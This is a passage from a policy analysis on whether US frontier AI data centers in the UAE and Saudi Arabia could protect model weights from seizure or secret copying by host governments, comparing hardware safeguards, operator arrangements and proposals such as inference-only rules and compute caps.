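If Humain or G42 operated the servers, the host would have little need for troops. It could give orders to the company's administrators, who would already be working in the data hall, and the lab might get no warning. The lab could still refuse to release keys, but its shutdown command would have to travel through a network that the company manages.

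An hour after the host forced its way in, the lab would have to assume that the host had a readable copy of the weights, because the host could probably use the company's accounts to read the memory of an ordinary server. A month later, the host could be running the model for its own ministries.

If the data center used confidential computing, the administrators' accounts should no longer reveal the weights, and the lab could withhold the keys at the next restart. Whether the host obtained the weights would then depend on how long the chips could withstand attacks by a state that held them. Gekker and colleagues write that current protections "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries." The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or attacks the hardware itself.

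Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist tampering by states needs another 18 months to four years of development. Counting from mid-2026, it would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Stargate UAE will reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, so the partners could fill the whole cluster with chips that lack this protection.

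### A host company with its own licensed copy

Under a plain license, the host company already has a readable copy of the weights, so the government could order the company to hand it over without forcing its way in. The host would have the same file after an hour as after a month, and the developer's only recourse would be a claim for breach of contract.

If the developer delivered the model in encrypted form and releases the key only to approved servers, the host could use the model only until the servers restarted or the authorization ran out, unless it had broken the chips' protection by then. The developer might learn of the seizure late, because it has no staff at the site and can't see how customers use the model.

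A government that worries about losing access has good reason to ask for a readable copy of the weights long before any crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on how countries can cope with American export controls on AI, advises dependent states to keep weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them. This advice covers open-weight models, but the same reasoning applies to a licensed copy of a closed model.

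### Is quiet copying more likely than open seizure?

A host could instead have an insider or its intelligence service copy the weights while the site kept running normally. This seems more likely than an open seizure, though the evidence is indirect. A seizure would put the host's chip supply, American partnerships and access to the next model at risk. It would also alert the lab, which might still have time to clear the servers.

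No seizure or secret copying of this kind is publicly known. Nobody could hide an armed takeover of a large data center, so the lack of reports is good evidence that none has happened. It is weaker evidence against secret copying, which a developer might never discover. According to IAPS, Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years, even though the owners of those networks controlled their own buildings. At a foreign site, the thief might be someone authorized to enter the building.

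The size of the weights makes them harder to copy unnoticed, but monitoring and speed limits on outgoing traffic work better against a foreign hacker than against the host, which may run parts of the network and doesn't need to get the file out of the country. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) recommends guarding against insiders through continual contact with both American and Emirati intelligence agencies, but the Emirati agencies are unlikely to expose their own agents.

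Gekker and colleagues consulted industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security. Such a strategy needs good detection to deter secret copying, but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the July 2026 export rule has left Washington with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. War on the Rocks proposes logging every access to the weights and letting US auditors review the logs, which would restore some of that visibility.

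Unexplained key releases or missing servers would be evidence of copying. A local product that behaved much like the lab's model would also be evidence, though distillation can produce such a product without theft of the weights.

A crisis could make open seizure more likely. A host that had already lost its chip supply would have little left to lose by seizing the data center. A host might also send in troops, even if it didn't want the weights, to stop the operator from switching off a service that its hospitals and ministries needed.

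### Shutdown and deletion plans

It is unclear whether any company has published a plan for shutting down or erasing a Gulf site in an emergency. Companies have good reason to keep the details secret, since a host that knew the plan could prepare for it.

Some of the companies' disclosures concern the opposite problem, how to keep a service running after an American cutoff. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Microsoft has pledged to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. Microsoft also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop service.

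The best public evidence of how quickly an operator could act is Anthropic's response to the export order of June 2026. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and switched off two models for all users. But its network was working and nobody was detaining its staff. Cutting off users is also easier than confirming that every server has cleared its memory.

Hardware could respond to a break-in without waiting for a person. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes enclosures with sensors that detect a breach and trigger a response. If the aim is to protect secrets, the response should delete all data and keys. A harsher response would permanently disable the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure whose physical properties generate the key. Tampering changes those properties even when the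 power is off, so the correct key is no longer available.

False alarms would be a serious problem on a large campus. Nvidia's GB300 racks hold 72 chips each. Suppose each rack had one sensor that gave a false alarm once in ten years:

- 35,000 chips ÷ 72 = about 486 racks
- 486 racks ÷ 10 years = about 49 false alarms a year, or nearly one a week

Deleting keys is a much better default than destroying chips at an inference site, where the lab has other copies of the weights. If an alarm only deleted keys, the operator would lose the use of one rack until it had inspected the equipment and reloaded the model. The operator would lose 72 chips almost every week if alarms destroyed them.

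An alarm that shut down the whole site would be far more disruptive, and firefighters might set it off as well as soldiers. They also arrive suddenly, open doors and cut the power, as they did at an AWS site in the UAE in March 2026. An enemy who wanted only to interrupt the service could try to trigger the alarm. Requiring approval from two people outside the country would prevent many mistakes, but it would use up some of the ten minutes. War on the Rocks recommends automatic failover, in which data centers in allied countries take over the work. A false alarm would then be less disruptive for customers whose data is allowed to leave the country.

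### The host's objection

A switch that protects the weights from the host also lets the United States turn off the host's AI services. European officials already complain that American technology gives the United States this kind of power. According to Chavez, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in June 2026 that one aim of its new sovereignty package was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

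The complaint has some basis. After Washington sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft reportedly warned the court to cut off his email account or lose all service. The June order against Anthropic's models also applied to allies. Chavez adds that the US government can revoke an export license without notice, and that no contract can override a sanctions order. American officials have called their promise of continued chip supplies to the UAE "ironclad", but Chavez points out that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cutoffs.

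The issue extends well beyond the Gulf. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, and 56% of those with reported AI uses. The researchers caution that a legal claim over an operator does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. If the host's troops occupied a data center, a US legal claim over its operator might not be enough to keep control.

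The objection is fair, because an American operator can't build a switch that works against theft but can't also be used on Washington's orders. Rules could still limit its use. Chavez would allow cutoffs of trusted partners only for specific reasons, including stealing weights, and would normally give the partner notice and a chance to fix the problem. Notice would defeat the purpose during a break-in, so that case would need the faster emergency procedure he also proposes. He wants AI systems behind essential public services to keep running even during a full cutoff.

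The operator could meet part of that demand with an emergency command that clears the closed weights but leaves the chips usable. The host would keep an open-weight model ready for its hospitals and ministries. This model might be less capable, but they would still have one to use if a political dispute cut off the closed model. A host would probably find this easier to accept than hardware that destroys itself.

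### What would the host still lack?

Even a host that openly seized a data center and obtained a readable copy of the weights would soon need new chips. Troops who seized an American data hall in the UAE might belong to an approved customer, because the Federal Register text of the July 2026 export rule lists the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces among the favored government agencies. But the United States could quickly withdraw that approval.

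Chinese suppliers might not fill the gap. Just Security estimated in 2025 that China's production of Huawei AI chips would fall short of domestic demand.

The host would also lose the manufacturers' support and software updates, and probably many engineers. The UAE is especially likely to lose engineers because it recruits so much of its workforce abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. G42 has experienced staff who could run a model, but the article describes the company as short of talent and capacity compared with the largest American cloud companies.

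After the seizure, the copied model would change only through whatever further training the host could do itself. The weights don't include the training data, the research code or the lab's plans for its next model. Open models would soon match the copied model, and an American lab would be unlikely to sell the host a newer one.

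## Is it wise to place US frontier computing in the Gulf?

The Trump administration and OpenAI support the Gulf sites, while many outside researchers would accept them only under conditions that US rules don't currently impose. Supporters make four main claims:

- The United States can't build enough power fast enough at home.
- The Gulf states will build anyway, with China if not with the United States.
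- American operators keep control in American hands.
- Security in the Gulf can match security at home.

The first two claims are reasons to send chips to the Gulf, but only the last two are about whether an American model's weights would be safe there.

### Can the United States build fast enough at home?

According to Institute for Progress figures cited by Transformer in late 2024, AI data centers worldwide would need 130 gigawatts more power by 2030, while total American generating capacity would probably grow by only 30 gigawatts. Gulf governments can build power plants quickly and override local opposition. Opposition to data centers in the United States has since grown, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) concludes that the United States has to expand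 through partners abroad to "outscale China".

The best test of this claim is a financial model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The paper estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries over 12 years of operation, counting chips, construction, power, taxes and revenue. An American site would be worth about $10 billion.

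Speed mattered most. A one-year delay would cost the American site about $543 million, while a doubling of its electricity price would cost $441 million. The Gulf's cheap energy is therefore a smaller advantage than it seems. The UAE is the fastest of the ten countries, but a typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, only two months less than in the United States. Projects take 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany.

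Those estimates leave out the war with Iran, which the researchers modeled separately.

| Scenario | Result for the UAE |
|---|---|
| No war | First of ten, about 3.5% ahead of the United States |
| Six-month delay, with somewhat higher building and insurance costs | About 1.7% behind the United States |
| One-year delay, with much higher building and insurance costs | Sixth, about 7.8% behind the United States |
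| Eighteen-month delay | Fourth |

The researchers call the model's conclusions tentative, and their timelines leave out early site selection and assume a favorable location, such as Texas. Phillips-Robins also advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration, which wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. But actual construction is consistent with the model's conclusions. Workers in Abu Dhabi took about 18 months to finish buildings for 200 megawatts, while an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts running in a similar time.

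Supporters can reply that the model compares single sites, whereas the shortage is about the total. The United States could be fast today and still run out of places with spare power. This is a fair point, but the Gulf can fill only a small part of the gap:

- 130 gigawatts of new demand − 30 gigawatts of new American supply = 100 gigawatts
- 5 gigawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus ÷ 100 gigawatts = 5%
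- 100 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than the roughly 800 that all six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023

There are also other ways to find power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the American and European grids could take about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if the centers cut their demand 1% of the time.

Chips are scarce too. In May 2025 Senate Democrats objected that filling the Gulf orders would probably make American customers wait longer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is a bigger problem for his company than chips. If he is right, some chips that went to the Gulf would otherwise have sat unused.

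Emirati officials argue that their money adds to American capacity. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Brett McGurk, a former US official who now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, doubts that the United States can win the AI race without partners with such capital. But allies have capital too, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

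The power shortage therefore justifies using the Gulf as one location among several, though it doesn't show that the United States has no alternative. It also gives no reason to put the most sensitive work there.

### Would the Gulf states turn to China?

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that selling chips to the UAE had helped make American technology a "dominant standard" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). OpenAI makes a related argument for its partner-country program, which it presents as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report by the think tank CNAS, warns that too many restrictions would encourage countries to look for other suppliers.

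At present China has few AI chips to offer Gulf states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that it made 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, measured by computing power, and would make 1–2% as many in 2026. A Gulf state could buy Chinese cloud services or run Chinese open models, but it would struggle to fill a gigawatt site with Chinese chips.

Emirati officials also deny that they are seeking alternatives to the United States. "We are not hedging," Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba says on the UAE Embassy's website. If he means it, the risk that the UAE will turn to China is small. But he said this as American chips were arriving, and the UAE's position might have changed if Washington had refused to supply them. CSIS describes the country as seeking to balance its relations with Washington and Beijing. Just Security sees Gulf investments in France, including a data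 center near Paris for the AI lab Mistral, as signs of a third option.

CNAS makes a more persuasive, longer-term version of the argument. China is investing heavily in chipmaking and could eventually offer a full alternative. Countries that had already built on American technology would then be less likely to switch.

Even so, this is an argument for selling chips. A Gulf company can use American chips to run open models or train its own without an American lab sending it closed weights.

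### Does an American operator keep control?

In 2025, American officials answered most security concerns by promising that American companies would run the sites. The July 2026 export rule, as published in the Federal Register, does not require this, and it also lets G42 and Core42 import chips without a license. Whether American companies run the sites now depends mainly on contracts and company policy.

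It's also unclear what would count as an American company. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised to make G42 a US company, mostly owned by American investors. Since the same staff could keep running the machines, a useful rule would have to be based on who holds the accounts and keys.

Suppose an established American cloud company really does run the machines. This reduces some risks much more than others.

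| Risk | Does an American operator reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Host company's administrators copy a running model | Yes, if the host company has no accounts |
| Host company controls the decryption keys | Yes, though a lab can also keep its keys at home when it rents from a host company |
| An employee betrays the lab | Partly, because the operator chooses its staff but many of them live under the host's authority |
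| The US government can't stop a service quickly | Yes, because it can give orders to an American company |
| Local courts or police demand entry | No |
| Host cuts off power, water or data cables | No |
| Host gains influence because moving the site would be costly | No |
| Missiles or drones hit the site | No, and an American name may attract them |

The concern in the last row became real in 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers. Sacks cited the attacks as evidence that the Emirati sites were not helping China, since Iran would hardly have bombed them otherwise. His reasoning is plausible, but it also implies that being on the American side makes a site a target.

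Washington has real power over a service that an American company runs, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. But the host country can still cut off the electricity, and its government can more easily pressure a company that has invested billions of dollars there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list this leverage among the advantages of hosting data centers, but acknowledge that a host does not automatically control the models on foreign-operated machines.

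The host's influence could grow with the size of the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to switch that share off. They expect AI data centers to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If the 5-gigawatt campus were finished by then, it would account for up to 5% of the total. The UAE could still have this leverage even if an American operator protected every model on the campus.

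An American operator makes it harder to copy the model weights secretly, because the host can't simply order a local administrator to do it. The operator therefore controls everyday access to the machines, but not the site itself.

### Can security there match security at home?

G42 told Semafor that it could safely house, and own, the most advanced chips. After the July rule, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The rule does help in one way, by letting the eight approved American companies import security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal imaging cameras, without applying for individual licenses.

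Researchers have been less confident. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that it would be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights" abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, agreed, partly because US intelligence is less able to investigate and prevent theft outside the country. An operator cannot fix this with better security at the site. Both men spoke before the 2025 deals, and the article was mainly about theft by China. The problem would be worse if the host were the thief, because its own police would be responsible for investigating the theft.

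Officials have often responded to a different concern, that chips would leak to China. Combs reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said AI racks weigh tonnes and are hard to smuggle. The weights of a large model, by contrast, fit on a single storage drive.

The UAE Embassy offers three examples of the UAE's record with sensitive American technology:

- **Chipmaking.** GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing, has produced classified chips for the United States for over 15 years. But it makes them in New York and Vermont, where American law applies. This supports trusting Emirati investors more than it supports moving sensitive work to Abu Dhabi.
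- **Nuclear power.** In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. This is a better comparison, because the technology is on Emirati soil. But inspectors can weigh nuclear fuel and notice if some is missing, whereas a copied model leaves the original in place.
- **Border control.** American customs officers work at the airport in Abu Dhabi and enforce US law there. The UAE might therefore accept American inspectors at a data center too.

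Saudi Arabia has made a more legal argument, with a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law govern some data centers in the kingdom. *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper Arab News, presents the Gulf states as partners in AI's physical infrastructure, much as they have been in oil. Just Security notes that even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize using AI over training new models. That goal would suit a policy of keeping American training in the United States.

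Supporters can fairly reply that American data centers are vulnerable to foreign states too, and that a new site in Abu Dhabi could have better security than an old one in Virginia. But the Abu Dhabi site would also need protection from its own host government, and no security plan for the Gulf sites that addresses this appears to be public.

### What do the main proposals offer?

CNAS proposes training frontier models only in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying partners such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia with less advanced computing under safeguards. This comes close to an "inference only" rule, under which Gulf sites would serve customers but not train new models. Such a rule would keep checkpoints and unreleased models out of the region. It also fits how the Commerce Department promoted the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, as a way to serve nearby users quickly. Brookings points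 out that training benefits much less from being near users.

A rule limiting Gulf data centers to inference would still leave finished model weights in the region. It would also have to cover automated research, which can look like ordinary customer traffic from outside.

Other proposals would limit how much computing goes abroad. Senators Warren and Rounds (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state asking for a rule encouraging companies to keep most of their frontier training capacity in the United States. They also wanted strong security requirements for overseas data centers, whoever owned them. The House Select Committee on China (2025) proposed setting limits by total computing power, since a quota of 500,000 chips a year allows more computing with each new generation of chips. A cap reduces the host country's leverage, but it doesn't make the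 model weights at permitted sites safer.

The House committee also wanted to keep frontier weights under US jurisdiction. Strictly applied, this could rule out any copies in the Gulf, because a server in Abu Dhabi is under Emirati jurisdiction no matter who owns the model. According to Axios (2025), two leading members of the committee had earlier suggested restricting access to some closed weights in any country that hosts Huawei's cloud. Saudi Arabia would probably have failed this test, because Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. But a government with no ties to China could pass the test and still copy a model for itself.

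Phillips-Robins and colleagues would work with the Gulf states but rely mainly on a loose coalition of democracies. Members that met shared security standards would get easier access to chips. They want to spread the risk and avoid depending on states that have close ties to China and an interest in AI surveillance. The plan's weakness is that it would be slow, since several of the democracies in their model take about three years to bring a site into operation.

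| Proposal | What it would protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only in the Gulf | Unreleased models and checkpoints | Finished weights |
| Cap on computing abroad | America's share of training capacity | Weights at the permitted sites |
| American operation as a condition | Administrator accounts and keys | Local law, dependence and attack |
| Binding agreement between governments | Inspection rights and agreed penalties | Secret copies that inspectors can't find |
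| Coalition of democracies | Against too much reliance on one region | Sites that remain in the Gulf |

The three proposals are compatible. An inference-only rule works particularly well with American operation, because the rule limits what a thief could take and American operation makes theft harder. An agreement between governments could add inspectors who report to Washington, which neither of the other two provides.

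Brookings proposes deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. This is the most sensible approach, because the four claims support some uses of the Gulf much better than others. But Brookings has not yet set any thresholds. Its August 2026 paper was the first in a nine-month series, and the project is funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which is one of the approved chip buyers.

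On present evidence, the Gulf is a reasonable place to run models that the public can already use, if an American company operates the machines and the lab keeps the encryption keys in the United States. It is a poor place for unreleased models or frontier training, because the United States can build data centers for that work almost as fast, and the theft of an unreleased model would harm the lab far more than the theft of one already in public use.

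The July US rule sets no limit on the number of chips and doesn't distinguish training from inference. In November, BIS removed the export control category that had covered closed weights. Bipartisan bills to tighten export controls were before Congress in 2026, but no limit on hosting weights abroad appears to have become law by early December.

Critics have also questioned how the government reached its decision. Just Security suggests that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner may have helped bring about the July rule. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. These criticisms are reasons not to treat the government's approval as proof that the sites are safe, though they don't show that the sites are unsafe.

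The next obvious opportunity to add conditions is April 6, 2027, when G42 and Core42 lose their license-free access unless BIS extends it. The rule as written requires only that they have become American companies. BIS could also require them to show that customers' weights are safe from the two companies' own administrators.
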